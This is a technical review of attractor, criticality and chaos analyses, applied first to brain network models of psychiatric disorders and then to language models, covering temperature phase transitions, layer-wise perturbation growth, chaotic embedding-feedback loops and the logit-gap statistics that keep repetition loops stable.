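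A brief input to unit 1 moved the network from one attractor to the other, and it stayed there after the input ended, despite noise with a variance of 0.02. Durstewitz and colleagues then changed the parameters slightly, so that the attractors moved closer together and their basins became shallower. The same noise now made the network switch back and forth without any input. In a third version, they made one basin smaller than the other. Noise soon knocked the network out of the smaller basin, so it stayed only briefly in the state with unit 1 active.

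In the equations, lowering the weights makes the basins shallower. If all the weights of 0.36 drop to 0.3, the attractors move in to ±0.75, and the shortest distance from either one to the dividing line falls from about 13 times the size of a typical random kick to 7.5 times. Below 0.25, only the middle state remains, so the network can't store which input came last, however little noise there is.

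The idea that some brain networks can be too stable while others are too unstable may be the most useful for psychiatry. Durstewitz and colleagues suggest that in depression, strong attractors in networks for emotion and thoughts about oneself could weaken those in networks for attention and decisions. A patient could then be stuck in rumination and easily distracted at the same time.

### How far the patient data go

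The model of obsessive-compulsive disorder fits some test results. Patients often have trouble switching from sorting by one feature, such as color, to sorting by another, such as shape. They are not generally impaired when the feature stays the same and only the rewarded choice is reversed. Rolls and colleagues say their theory predicts this, because the machinery for detecting a missing reward is intact. But a network stuck in a deep basin should have trouble with reversals too, so the theory fits the data only with the extra assumption that this machinery is intact.

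The chemical evidence is also mixed. Rolls and colleagues cite raised glutamate in patients' spinal fluid, genes involved in glutamate signaling, and signs that riluzole, a drug that can reduce glutamate release, helps some patients. But one paper they cite for increased glutamate function, by David Rosenberg and colleagues (2004), reports reduced glutamate-related concentrations in the anterior cingulate cortex of children with the disorder. The theory predicts overactivity in this region, among others.

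Rolls has more evidence for the model of schizophrenia. Patients have fewer of the dendritic spines on which neurons receive excitatory input, and several markers of GABA inhibition are low. Ketamine, which blocks NMDA receptors, can cause similar symptoms. These findings support the individual parts of the model, but brain imaging provides only indirect evidence on whether they produce shallow basins in patients.

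The main imaging study that Rolls describes compared resting brain activity in 123 patients with chronic schizophrenia and 136 healthy people. It measured functional connectivity, the correlation between the activity of two brain regions. Many of these correlations were weaker in the patients, and in many regions they also varied more over time. A separate group of first-episode patients showed similar but somewhat smaller differences.

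Rolls interprets the extra variability as a sign of unstable attractors, but the weaker correlations could explain some of it. An estimate of a correlation r from n independent samples has a random error of about (1 − r²)/√n. This error is about 40% larger when the true correlation is 0.3 than when it is 0.6, even if the brain is equally stable in both cases.

A second study, with 181 patients and 208 controls, estimated the direction of influence between brain regions. On average, the connections that carry information forward from the senses were weaker in the patients, and those running backward tended to be stronger. Rolls suggests that, as a result, what people see and hear could do too little to correct their inner world. If so, part of the disorder would come from the input the networks receive rather than the depth of their basins.

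The models also explain little about the long timescales of illness. If the escape rate is constant, a state with a 98% chance of lasting about two and a half seconds typically lasts around two minutes, while severely affected patients can spend many hours a day in obsessional thinking. Psychosis comes in episodes, and a fixed change in receptor currents doesn't explain why an episode begins or ends. The models don't explain the content of obsessions either. Rolls and colleagues speculate that worries about germs and danger are common because such worries are useful in moderation, but they say this is not part of the theory.

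The theory is hard to refute because it is so flexible. Durstewitz and colleagues point out that very different biological causes can have the same effect on the dynamics, and that the same dynamics can produce different symptoms in different brain regions. An overly stable state might cause ringing in the ears in an auditory area and repeated bad choices in the orbitofrontal cortex. This could explain why disorders overlap so much, but it also lets a supporter fit almost any symptom by choosing the right region. In schizophrenia, even the direction of the change is uncertain. Daniel Durstewitz and Jeremy Seamans have argued that altered dopamine signaling could make attractors too shallow through one type of receptor and too deep through another, so that some memory failures come from distraction and others from getting stuck.

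Repetitive thoughts could also come from a limit cycle, an attractor in which the system keeps repeating the same sequence, rather than from a deep valley. Durstewitz and colleagues note that a true limit cycle would usually produce one or a few sharp peaks in a recording's frequency spectrum, unlike random hops between states.

Distractibility, too, could come from shallow basins, unusually strong noise or overly powerful inputs. Durstewitz and colleagues expect these causes to call for different treatments and argue that recordings can in principle separate them. In the double well, halving the height of the surface cuts the mean escape time about sixfold, and doubling the noise cuts it about twelvefold. The two changes would be hard to tell apart from lapses of attention alone. A distractor of known strength would distinguish them, because halving the surface also halves the steady input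 needed to force a switch, while extra noise leaves that threshold unchanged.

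## Are language models critical or metastable?

Nobody has shown that language models are critical in the sense neuroscientists use for brains, and the main attempt to measure their metastability gave values that unrelated signals would also give. The best-supported finding is that text from several small models changes from repetitive to incoherent around a particular sampling temperature. Researchers also use "critical" to describe untrained networks and the errors of long-running agents, but none of these results implies the others.

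### A proposal and its predictions

One proposal, posted on an online forum for alignment research, is that modern language models operate near a phase transition, as brains do according to the critical brain hypothesis. A phase transition is a sharp change in a system's overall behavior when some setting passes a threshold, as when a magnet loses its magnetization when it is heated past a certain temperature. The argument rests on resemblances between language models and systems near a critical point. A small disturbance can affect the whole of such a system, and similarly, a single prompt or a few steps of extra training can sometimes turn a helpful model harmful. Systems near a critical point also respond slowly, and some networks likewise learn to generalize only long after they have memorized their training data.

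The proposal makes three predictions. Correlations among a model's internal representations should reach further as the number of layers grows. Activation avalanches (unbroken cascades of large activations across layers or tokens) should follow a power law with an exponent near 1.5 just before a new ability appears. Safety training during a critical window should need ten to a hundred times less reward signal than the same training after the model has converged.

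No one appears to have tested any of these on a transformer language model. The closest test of avalanches, *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), used LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. Avalanche sizes followed a power law with a cutoff in the smallest network at its best stage of training, but the exponent changed substantially with the threshold for counting a unit as active. The larger networks stayed subcritical throughout training. If transformers behave the same way, this trend with size is evidence against the proposal.

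The threshold problem is worse in a transformer. Beggs and Plenz could define an avalanche by the silence before and after it, but every unit in a transformer produces a number at every layer, so the threshold alone determines where an avalanche starts and stops. The prediction about correlations is also a weak test of criticality, because each block adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, which makes neighboring layers resemble each other in any deep transformer, whether or not it is critical.

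The proposal acknowledges that apparent power laws may come from small systems or from mixing unlike parts, and that brains compute very differently from language models. It argues that monitoring for criticality is still worthwhile because it takes little effort, while ignoring a real transition would miss a chance to make models safer. This is a fair argument for taking measurements but a poor one for scheduling safety training around them, because a wrong indicator would lead developers to concentrate that training at the wrong time.

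### A metastability score for GPT-2

Ugail and Howard (2026) apply the brain measures to a language model most directly, in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-2-medium (345 million parameters, 24 blocks) generate 256 tokens at a time under five conditions, with 15 runs each. The first condition used prompts that asked for structured reasoning, such as a proof that two odd numbers have an even sum. The second asked the model to repeat a word or phrase. The other three used the reasoning prompts again, but each added a disruption. One made sampling very noisy (temperature 2.5), one removed 12 of the 16 attention heads (the parts of a block that bring in information from earlier tokens) from each of the last four blocks, and one added random noise to the weights of those blocks.

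At each token, Ugail and Howard recorded 32 activations from each of blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10, for a total of 128 channels. They computed two quantities from these recordings.

The Hurst exponent H measures how long fluctuations persist. For each channel, they kept a running total of the deviations from its mean, cut it into windows of 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens, and fitted a straight line in each window. H is the rate at which the typical distance from the line grows with window length, on logarithmic scales. In theory, a signal without memory has an H of 0.5, and a persistent one has a higher H. They then converted H into a tuned score,

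exp(−(H − 0.7)² / (2 · 0.15²))

which peaks at 0.7, a typical value for EEG recordings of people who are awake. They call this choice a heuristic, since no one knows the right value for a transformer.

Metastability, M, is the standard deviation of synchrony over time, a measure taken from neuroimaging. It is computed after filtering the channels to keep waves about 7 to 20 tokens long. The combined index averages the tuned score and M after each is standardized across all 75 runs.

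| Condition | H | Tuned score | M | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.721 | 0.986 | 0.041 | 0.411 |
| Repetition | 0.672 | 0.891 | 0.039 | −0.575 |
| Reasoning, noisy sampling | 0.691 | 0.942 | 0.040 | −0.194 |
| Reasoning, heads removed | 0.722 | 0.987 | 0.039 | 0.167 |
| Reasoning, noisy weights | 0.717 | 0.979 | 0.040 | 0.191 |

The numbers don't support Ugail and Howard's interpretation of the index, which would make it a direct internal measure of rigidity. Ugail and Howard interpret the low index under repetition as a sign of rigid coordination and the high index for reasoning as a sign of flexible coordination.

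If the phases of the 128 channels were unrelated, the standard deviation of synchrony would be about √((4 − π)/(4N)), or 0.041 for N = 128, and a short run would tend to give slightly less. The values for all five conditions fall between 0.039 and 0.041. The channels may still be coordinated, but these values are not evidence of it. A simple control would be to shift each channel by a random number of tokens and compute M again. The shift keeps each channel's own rhythm but destroys its coordination with the others.

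Most of the contrast between repetition and the damaged models comes from the other half of the index. Repetition and head removal have the same M to three decimals, but their indices differ by 0.74. Under noisy sampling, the average H is 0.691, closer to the supposed optimum of 0.7 than the 0.721 for reasoning, yet the tuned score is lower. Because Ugail and Howard calculate the tuned score for each run before averaging, this can happen only if the noisy runs scatter more widely around 0.7. So greater similarity between runs can raise the index. The borrowed optimum is also on a different scale from their measurements, because with windows this short, a signal with no memory has a measured H of about 0.57 or slightly higher, not 0.5.

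The results for the damaged models have a simpler explanation. The damage is in blocks 20 to 23, after all the recorded blocks. Information passes from earlier blocks to later ones, so the damage can affect the recordings only by changing which tokens the model picks, which then become input. If the intact and damaged models read the same text, their recordings would be identical. Any effect of the damage on the recordings therefore comes from differences in the texts the models wrote. In blocks 1 and 4 alone, the model with missing heads even scored higher than the intact one, 0.444 against 0.196.

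The statistics are also inconsistent. From the published error bars, the difference between reasoning and repetition has a t value of about 7.9, but Ugail and Howard report 2.48, which was not significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Of the four comparisons with reasoning, only the one with noisy sampling was significant. The conditions also differed in temperature as well as task, with the repetition runs at 0.7 and the ordinary reasoning runs at 1.0. GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions, so asking it for a proof does not guarantee any reasoning.

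### Three other meanings of "critical"

| Sense | What varies | On one side | On the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order and chaos | Size of the random starting weights | Different inputs become alike | Nearly identical inputs become very different |
| Critical temperature | Randomness of sampling | Repetitive text | Incoherent text |
| Self-organized criticality | Nothing that anyone sets | Errors stay small | Errors spread without limit |

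Before training, a network's weights are random. If each layer shrinks the difference between two inputs by 10%, 100 layers reduce it to about 0.003% of its original size. If each layer enlarges the difference by 10%, it grows about 14,000-fold, unless the units saturate first. Signals and training gradients can pass through many layers at the boundary between these two regimes, which are called order and chaos. According to Farid, one of the few proved results about criticality in networks is that distance from this boundary determines how deep a network can be and still train. But the result applies to untrained networks, so it implies little about refusals or personas.

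Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, estimated how strongly each of 80 trained image classifiers amplified activity across its layers. All 80 were supercritical, but those closer to the critical point tended to be more accurate. Measures of criticality alone explained 32 to 50% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 7 to 20% for measures of size. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, penalizing distance from the critical point during training raised accuracy. That experiment is better evidence than the correlation because it changed the dynamics directly.

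None of the 80 networks is a language model, and residual connections complicate the comparison. A residual network with every block removed passes each difference through unchanged, so it is exactly at the critical value even though it computes nothing. A trained transformer may be near that value mainly because it has residual connections. Farid adds that the number of layers is small and fixed, so the transition could not be sharp in any case.

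In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024) studied how temperature affects the text generated by a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. They labeled each word by its part of speech and measured how strongly a proper noun at one position predicts another later in the text.

At temperature 0.4, this correlation leveled off at a positive value as the distance between words grew. At 1.6, it fell quickly. At 1, it followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.2. The researchers also added up the correlations over all distances. Below a temperature of about 1, the sum grew in proportion to the length of the text, up to the longest sequences of about 1,000 labels. Above 1, it settled at a limit. Larger Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, behaved similarly, as did small models of five other languages.

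A revised version from June 2026 tracked the change through training. The change was absent at the start and appeared after about 128 of 143,000 steps. The wide variety of repeated passages at low temperature appeared later, after about 1,000 steps. The model must therefore have learned both from text.

Nakaishi and colleagues conclude that natural language itself is critical, and point out that the model fits real text best at a temperature near 1. But training minimizes the model's prediction error at temperature 1, so the fit should be best there with or without a phase transition. A model that has learned its data well should also reproduce the power laws of ordinary text at that temperature.

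Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, built a control for this argument, an artificial language generated by a branching tree. One symbol produces two, each of those produces two more, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 tokens. Because they wrote the rules, they could compute the exact probability of every next token and sample at any temperature without training a neural network. The shared information between tokens followed a power law at every temperature they tested. Higher temperatures reduced the shared information and made the power law steeper, but Kühn and Rosenow found no critical point.

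The correlation follows a power law because the distance between two tokens in the tree grows only with the logarithm of their distance in the text. Suppose each step along a branch multiplies the correlation by 0.8. Two tokens 8 positions apart in the text are about 6 steps apart in the tree, and two tokens 64 positions apart are about 12 steps apart. The correlation therefore falls from 0.26 to 0.07 between those two distances, whereas if it declined exponentially with text distance, it would fall almost to zero. More generally, tokens r positions apart are about 2·log₂ r steps apart, so if each step multiplies the correlation by q, it falls to r^(−2·log₂(1/q)), which is a power law for any q below 1.

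So a power law in generated text is not evidence of a critical temperature. But the control does not explain everything in the Pythia experiments. The artificial language never showed the plateau that Nakaishi and colleagues found at low temperature, and loops cannot form in its fixed tree. The plateau and the growing sum are therefore better evidence of a transition than the power law. Kühn and Rosenow say that their result doesn't exclude a transition in real models. Their range is also limited, since at high temperatures noise left as few as three levels of the tree to fit.

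Other studies place the change elsewhere. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) reports peaks near temperatures of 0.02 and 0.5 for one prompt, with strong differences between prompts. The peak near 0.5 also appeared in a simple model that picks words by overall frequency and ignores context. The paper therefore suggests calling that peak a crossover, or gradual change, rather than a phase transition.

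Of the three senses, this one is closest to rigidity and instability, because too little randomness produces repetition and too much produces incoherence. But it has limited application, since many current models rarely repeat themselves even at low temperatures. Nakaishi and colleagues suggest that with long context windows and various practical fixes, the text would have to be much longer before repetition set in. Temperature also can't explain why a model keeps its persona in one conversation but loses it in another at the same temperature.

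In **self-organized criticality**, a system reaches a critical point without anyone tuning it. The standard example is a sandpile that steepens as grains drop onto it one at a time, until avalanches of many sizes hold it near a critical slope. *PLDR-LLMs Reason At Self-Organized Criticality* (2026) claims that models with one unusual language model architecture can reason if their training brings them to a similar critical point. The paper uses the model's internal outputs to measure reasoning and treats benchmark scores as unnecessary in this framework. Without an independent measure of reasoning, it is hard to check whether criticality causes it.

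Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, looked for self-organized criticality in agents, which are language models that take many actions toward a goal. At each step they measured the error between the task state implied by the agent's actions and the true state. An error avalanche is an unbroken run of steps with the error above a threshold, and its size is the total error during the run.

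In a puzzle environment, researchers injected increasing stress, and the stress predicted collapse almost perfectly, with a score of 0.979, where 0.5 is guessing. But a threshold that appears when experimenters increase the stress is the opposite of self-organization. In a simulated customer-service task without injected stress, early signs of trouble predicted later failure with a score of only 0.616, and task difficulty predicted failure about as well.

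The avalanche sizes in the customer-service task did not follow a pure power law. Distributions with an upper limit or a lognormal shape fitted better. A two-state model, in which the agent is either right or wrong and tends to stay that way, explained much of the clustering. Avalanches were larger in longer puzzles, but this would happen without criticality too, because longer tasks leave room for a longer run of errors.

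Persistence can even produce the exponents associated with criticality. If an agent in error has a fixed chance of recovering at each step, long runs of errors are exponentially rare. But when many tasks are pooled, with recovery chances spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability that a run lasts exactly n steps is 1/(n(n + 1)), which for long runs is a power law with exponent 2. Beggs and Plenz found the same exponent for the durations of neuronal avalanches, but here it comes only from mixing easy and hard tasks.

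Song and Cai describe their results as structured critical dynamics, but they find no support for a universal or sharply defined critical regime. Their most useful result on rigidity comes from a simulated household, where agents were in shallow basins rather than stuck in deep ones. The agents soon abandoned mistaken beliefs about the state of the task, but they often abandoned correct ones too.

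### Reasoning as switching between regimes

A model of reasoning with distinct regimes seems promising for finding metastability. Carson and Reisizadeh fitted their four-regime model to final-layer activations across about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps. They worked in 40 dimensions, which account for about half of the variance.

Switching between regimes improves prediction. On held-out data, the full model explained 74% of the variance in the next state, compared with 58% for a single-regime version in the same 40 dimensions. A version fitted to Llama-2-70B on math problems explained 73% of the variance for that model and task, 65% for the same model on another set of questions, and only 37 to 48% for Mistral-7B. If these regimes are real features of reasoning, much of their detail is specific to a model family.

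These regimes are not necessarily metastable states. Carson and Reisizadeh found them by clustering the part of each jump that a simple linear rule failed to predict, whereas a valley would appear as a cluster of positions where the activations stay for a while. They also discarded the smallest jumps as noise, but a system resting in a valley would produce mostly small jumps. To be metastable, a regime must last much longer than the activations take to settle within it. A regime that continues with probability p at each sentence lasts 1/(1 − p) sentences on average, or ten sentences for p = 0.9.

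Their experiment with misinformation is more suggestive. They planted false claims in about 3,000 chains of reasoning, each around 50 sentences long, from Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B, and repeatedly checked how likely the model was to call the claim true. In most chains, this probability either stayed near 0 or jumped to near 1. A separate model with three regimes correctly predicted whether the probability would end up high or low in 88% of cases for Llama and 85% for Gemma.

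Two preferred positions with fast jumps between them are consistent with a double well. However, the planted text remains in the context, so the model may just be responding to its input. Testing for hysteresis, by adding the misinformation bit by bit and then removing it, would help distinguish these two explanations.

### What a convincing test would need

A good fit to a power law is not enough to show that a system is critical. *Mass Conservation as an Inductive Bias for Self-Organized Criticality in NCA Reservoirs* (2026), a study of cellular automata, uses a standard check of the fit. It generates 1,000 artificial data sets from the fitted law, and the real data pass if at least 10% of those sets fit the law worse than the real data do. According to the paper, passing shows only that a power law is possible, and a small sample may pass trivially. Matching exponents are not enough to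 show criticality either, as Sipling and colleagues argue for brains.

Researchers therefore have to run the same analysis on systems known not to be critical. For text, the tree-based language is such a system. For agents, a two-state model would be fitted separately to each task, so that differences between tasks can't create the power law. For activity across layers, the baseline is a network with its blocks removed, and the trained model has to differ from it in a way that criticality predicts. For internal recordings, the intact and altered models should process the same text.

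To test for criticality, researchers also need a setting they can vary in both directions. The change in behavior should become sharper as the system grows, and different measures should show it happening at the same value of that setting. Nakaishi and colleagues come closest to such a test by varying temperature, but their sequences stop at about 1,000 labels, while current models handle far longer contexts.

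Language models are easier to study than brains in one respect. Wilting and Priesemann had to correct for neurons their electrodes missed, whereas researchers can record every activation in an open model, change one, and follow the effect through every later layer and token. They could measure directly how a disturbance spreads, without relying on avalanches. To test for metastability, they could check whether the activations or the text return to their earlier state after a small push, then time how long that state lasts without one.

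Even a model that passed such a test might fail for reasons unrelated to criticality. To connect criticality with behavior, researchers would have to move a model toward or away from its critical point while holding its size and training data fixed, and count how often it loops, drops its persona or complies with a jailbreak.

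## Do small disturbances grow, and why do repetition loops hold?

Small disturbances grow inside a language model, though far less than its individual layers would allow. In ordinary generation, they often have no visible effect on the text until one token changes, and then the wording can become completely different. Repetition loops, by contrast, become more stable: the more often a model has repeated a phrase, the less likely random sampling is to break the pattern.

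### How fast two states separate

The finite-time Lyapunov exponent measures this growth. Follow two nearby states for K steps, and the exponent is

Λ = (1/K) · ln(distance after K steps / distance at the start)

for a very small starting distance in whichever direction grows most. A positive exponent means that the states separate, a negative one that they converge. At 0.5 per step, a difference of one millionth grows to size 1 in about 28 steps. Chaos theory usually takes the limit of infinitely many steps, but a pass through the layers is too short for that.

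Suppose two activation vectors start at (1, 1) and (1.01, 1), and each layer doubles the first entry and halves the second. After three layers, the vectors are (8, 0.125) and (8.08, 0.125). The distance between them has grown from 0.01 to 0.08, which gives an exponent of ln(8)/3, or 0.69 per layer. But the vectors have also become longer, so the difference relative to their length has grown only from 0.7% to 1.0%, an exponent of 0.12 per layer.

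Suppose instead that the second layer halves the first entry and doubles the second. The difference goes from 0.01 to 0.02 and back to 0.01. Each layer can double some disturbance, but the two together leave every disturbance unchanged.

Farid measured both effects in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. Farid corrected for the growth of the vectors themselves and found that the average layer of the 70-million-parameter model could enlarge a disturbance about twofold before training and tenfold after it (exponents of 0.75 and 2.32). In the 160-million-parameter model, the exponent rose from 0.59 to 2.17.

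The network as a whole changed much less. Without that correction, its exponent per layer rose from 0.87 to about 1.1 in the smaller model and from 0.45 to 0.58 in the larger one. The smaller model's exponent settled within the first 3% of training. Over the larger model's 12 layers, an exponent of 0.58 per layer amplifies the worst possible disturbance about a thousandfold. If each layer's most sensitive direction had fed straight into the next layer's, the factor would have been in the tens of trillions. So training made each layer more sensitive but turned the layers' sensitive directions away from one another. The measurements cover only two small models and eight prompts of 16 tokens, and Farid leaves open whether this misalignment predicts robustness.

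### What each part of a layer does

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) analyzed the individual layers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to write out its reasoning. They got qualitatively the same results for the layers of a second model, Phi-4-mini.

The feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, amplified disturbances in its most sensitive direction at every layer. It also amplified random disturbances on average, except in the first few layers.

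Attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, could also amplify disturbances at every layer. A disturbance changes both the information that attention mixes and how heavily it weights each piece. The maximum amplification grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. Copying alone could produce this growth. If one token passes its disturbance on to 100 others, the total disturbance is ten times as large, even though no single token is more disturbed than the first.

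Normalization rescales each token's vector to a standard size. This removes the part of a disturbance that points along the vector and divides the rest by the typical size of the vector's entries. If the entries are around 10, the rest shrinks tenfold. Jaca and colleagues therefore describe normalization as a counterweight to the other two parts. But if the entries were around 0.1, the same division would enlarge the rest tenfold.

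Because of the residual connection, the original disturbance also travels around each block unchanged, including the part that normalization removes.

In the full model, a disturbance to one token grew quickly in the first few layers, leveled off in the middle and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers, its size was proportional to its starting size, down to the limit set by rounding errors. This is amplification but not yet chaos, which requires nearby states to keep separating for as long as the system runs while the system stays within bounds.

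### Claims of chaos

Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* that language models are chaotic systems, based partly on a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" that they calculate layer by layer in Qwen2-14B. But Qwen2-14B has only 40 layers, each with its own weights, so it has no long-run behavior in which to observe chaos. They also found that activations became about 32% longer per layer in the first ten layers and 8% longer after that. In the example with two vectors, growth in length accounts for most of the exponent, so a layer-by-layer exponent is hard to interpret unless it is corrected for this growth.

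Jaca and colleagues looked for chaos in generated text. They ran their model at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely token, and added a disturbance of about 0.0004 to the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens. In about 90% of cases, the disturbed and undisturbed runs at first produced the same tokens. The distance between their activations sometimes shrank, which gave a negative exponent. Then the runs produced different tokens and the distance jumped.

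An exponential curve fitted this pattern badly, and Jaca and colleagues could not get a robust overall exponent, so they measured the number of tokens before the first difference instead. Their results show sensitivity, but a threshold can cause that without exponential growth. For example, rounding is not chaotic, yet it turns 0.4999 into 0 and 0.5001 into 1. Likewise, when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny disturbance can change which one is chosen even if it hasn't grown.

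Another of their experiments suggests that the disturbed prompt acts more like a lasting change of input than a single push. They restricted attention to a window of the most recent tokens. With a one-token window, the runs never separated, and with very short windows they separated almost at once. With medium windows they again never separated, because the disturbed prompt left the window before any token had changed. With long windows, which still included the prompt, the runs separated, but later than with very short ones.

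*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) provides much stronger evidence of chaos, but in a different process. The loop averages the embeddings of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds this average back as the next input instead of picking a single token. Some recent reasoning methods use similar feedback. In Jones's version, the model receives only the fixed prompt and the latest average, so the context doesn't grow and the loop can return to an earlier state.

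This loop either settled into repeating text or behaved chaotically, depending on the temperature. In four long sweeps, chaos appeared at temperatures between about 0.63 and 1.9, alternating with ranges where the text repeated. The largest exponents in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models were 0.30 to 0.88 per step. At those rates, a difference of one millionth grows to full size in about 15 to 50 steps.

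The growth of small disturbances in this loop depends on the network's amplification, how widely the embeddings of the competing tokens are spread, and a factor of 1/T, where T is the temperature. At low temperatures one token usually has nearly all the probability, so the spread vanishes, and at high temperatures 1/T is small. Both effects limit growth, so chaos appears at intermediate temperatures, where several tokens compete.

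| Work | What repeats | Models | Temperature | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | Layers in one pass | Pythia, 70 and 160 million parameters | None | About 1.1 and 0.58 per layer after training |
| Jaca and colleagues | Picking the most likely token | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0 | No robust value; negative before the first different token |
| Jones | Feeding back an averaged embedding | Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 and Llama-3, 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | About 0.63 to 1.9 for chaos without steering | Up to 0.30 to 0.88 per step in the 7- and 8-billion models |

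Steering, which alters activations while the model runs, made chaos more common in Jones's loops, but the meaning of the steering direction seemed to matter little. In one scan of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction derived from philosophical sentences made 6.8% of the tested settings chaotic, compared with 7.6 to 12.5% for three random directions of the same size.

The loop also has attractors in the strict mathematical sense. Using a calculation that tracks every rounding error, Jones proved that Qwen2.5-0.5B has two at the same temperature and steering strength. In one, the model writes "is it" over and over, and in the other it repeats a blank line followed by "The existence". The loop's starting point determines which one it settles into.

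A third proven attractor is a cycle of eight steps. Each step enlarges some disturbances, by up to 21-fold, but a full cycle shrinks all of them. As with Pythia's layers, the sensitivity of single steps does not reliably predict the stability of the whole.

### Why sampled text is different

Jones does not claim that ordinary sampling is chaotic. Suppose a disturbance shifts the probabilities of two tokens from 70% and 30% to 71% and 29%. The continuous loop feeds back a slightly different average, and the next step can enlarge the difference. Ordinary sampling with the same random numbers picks the same token 99 times out of 100. The next input token is then identical, and the disturbance remains only in the activations stored for earlier tokens. One time in 100, the tokens differ and the texts may diverge immediately.

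If the two runs use different random numbers, they can separate without any disturbance. A Lyapunov exponent for sampled text would have to exclude the separation caused by random sampling. According to Farid, nobody has measured this exponent for ordinary token generation.

Two runs can diverge in wording early and still behave the same way. For example, both can refuse a request but phrase the refusal differently from the third word on. Jones tested something similar by giving three reasoning models the same school math problems twice, changing only how the processor grouped the requests, which changes the rounding errors. When both runs finished within the length limits, the final answer changed in none of 477 cases with ordinary sampling and in 3 of 480 with averaged embeddings. Nearly all the changed answers came from problems where at least one run hit a limit. Problems that finish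 in time may be easier, so these rates may not apply to reasoning in general.

Chaos in the continuous loop also did not predict errors in sampled answers. Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on multiplication prompts whose loop was chaotic, but the gap disappeared once Jones accounted for problem difficulty.

Text can also be stable while the underlying state is unstable. Along one line of settings, Jones found 182 chaotic loops, and in 65 of them the sequence of most likely tokens repeated exactly for all 2,000 steps. The strongest case had an exponent of 0.091 per step but still cycled through the same seven tokens, because the probabilities kept changing without changing which token was most likely. A monitor that reads only the text would classify this loop as stuck.

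### Why a repetition loop holds

Repetition loops are the best-measured case of a language model in an overly stable state. Farid had GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M each continue 40 prompts for 320 tokens, always picking the most likely next token. For each model, 37 of the 40 runs ended in a loop, typically repeating a passage of 22 or 23 tokens.

To leave a loop, the model has to sample a different token at some point. It gives every possible token a score, the logit, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(logit/T). If the loop's next token leads its only serious rival by a gap Δ, the probability of leaving at that step is

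P = e^(−Δ/T) / (1 + e^(−Δ/T))

When Δ is much larger than T, this is close to e^(−Δ/T). The Arrhenius law for reaction rates has the same form, and Kramers' escape rate contains the same exponential. The logit gap corresponds to the barrier and the temperature to the noise. Unlike the particle in two wells, which has to climb the barrier gradually, the sampler can leave the loop in a single draw.

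The table applies this formula to the median gap at the weakest point of Farid's GPT-2 loops.

| Repetition | Gap Δ | Escape probability at T = 0.3 | Escape probability at T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.36 | 23% | 37% |
| 6th | 2.33 | 0.04% | 3.5% |
| 20th | 3.63 | 0.0006% | 0.6% |

By the sixth repetition, the model is about 80 times as likely to escape the loop at a temperature of 0.7 as at 0.3. A model can leave a real loop in several ways, so its total probability of escape is somewhat higher.

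The law predicts that at low temperatures, the logarithm of the escape probability, plotted against 1/T, falls along a straight line whose steepness equals the gap. In twelve GPT-2 loops, the ratio of steepness to gap ranged from 1.05 to 1.12. It is slightly above 1 because exits with larger gaps also contribute to the slope. This close agreement is unsurprising, since the law follows almost directly from the sampling formula. The experiment adds measurements of the gap's size and how it changes.

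The gap grows because each repetition adds another copy of the passage to the context, which makes the model more confident that the passage will continue. The gap was larger in the sixth repetition than in the second in all 36 GPT-2 loops that Farid compared, and in 35 of 37 Pythia loops. In most loops it then leveled off, at a median of 4.2 in GPT-2 and 3.6 in Pythia.

Because of this ceiling, the escape probability stays above some fixed value, so every loop eventually ends under plain sampling. If the gap kept growing by a fixed amount with each repetition, the escape probabilities would shrink so fast that some runs would never leave the loop. Even with the ceiling, the wait can be very long. At a gap of 4.2 and a temperature of 0.3, a single rival token gets chosen about once in 1.2 million draws.

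Whether a model stays in a loop therefore depends on how long it runs. Farid calculated the temperature at which a loop has a 50% chance of surviving. For the median GPT-2 loop, this temperature was 0.67 over one repetition and 0.40 over 1,024 repetitions. At a temperature of 0.5, that loop would probably survive one repetition but not a thousand.

Top-p sampling, a common setting, can make a loop permanent. It keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. If the loop's next token has a probability of at least p at every step, the model can't leave the loop. With p = 0.9 and a single rival token whose logit is 4.2 lower, this happens at any temperature below about 1.9. Additional rivals lower that limit.

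Loops were harder to leave in larger models. Across Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, the gap leveled off at 3.0, 3.6, 4.5 and 4.8, respectively. The temperature at which a loop had an even chance of surviving 16 repetitions rose from 0.43 to 0.64. These figures don't measure how often a model enters a loop, so they don't imply that larger models repeat themselves more.

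### Between repetition and incoherence

Farid measured the gap between repetition and incoherence by sampling 200-token continuations at twelve temperatures and comparing them with human writing. A continuation counted as repetitive if it reused four-token sequences more often than 95% of the human passages did, and as incoherent if its perplexity under another language model was higher than that of 90% of the human passages.

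The share of coherent text peaked at a temperature of 0.8, at 82% for GPT-2 and 71% for Pythia-160M, and was below 25% at 0.6 and 0.9. Most prompts gave coherent text at only about two of the twelve temperatures, and a few at none. The temperature range that produced coherent text was wider for larger Pythia models. This range lies slightly below the critical temperature of about 1 that Nakaishi and colleagues reported.

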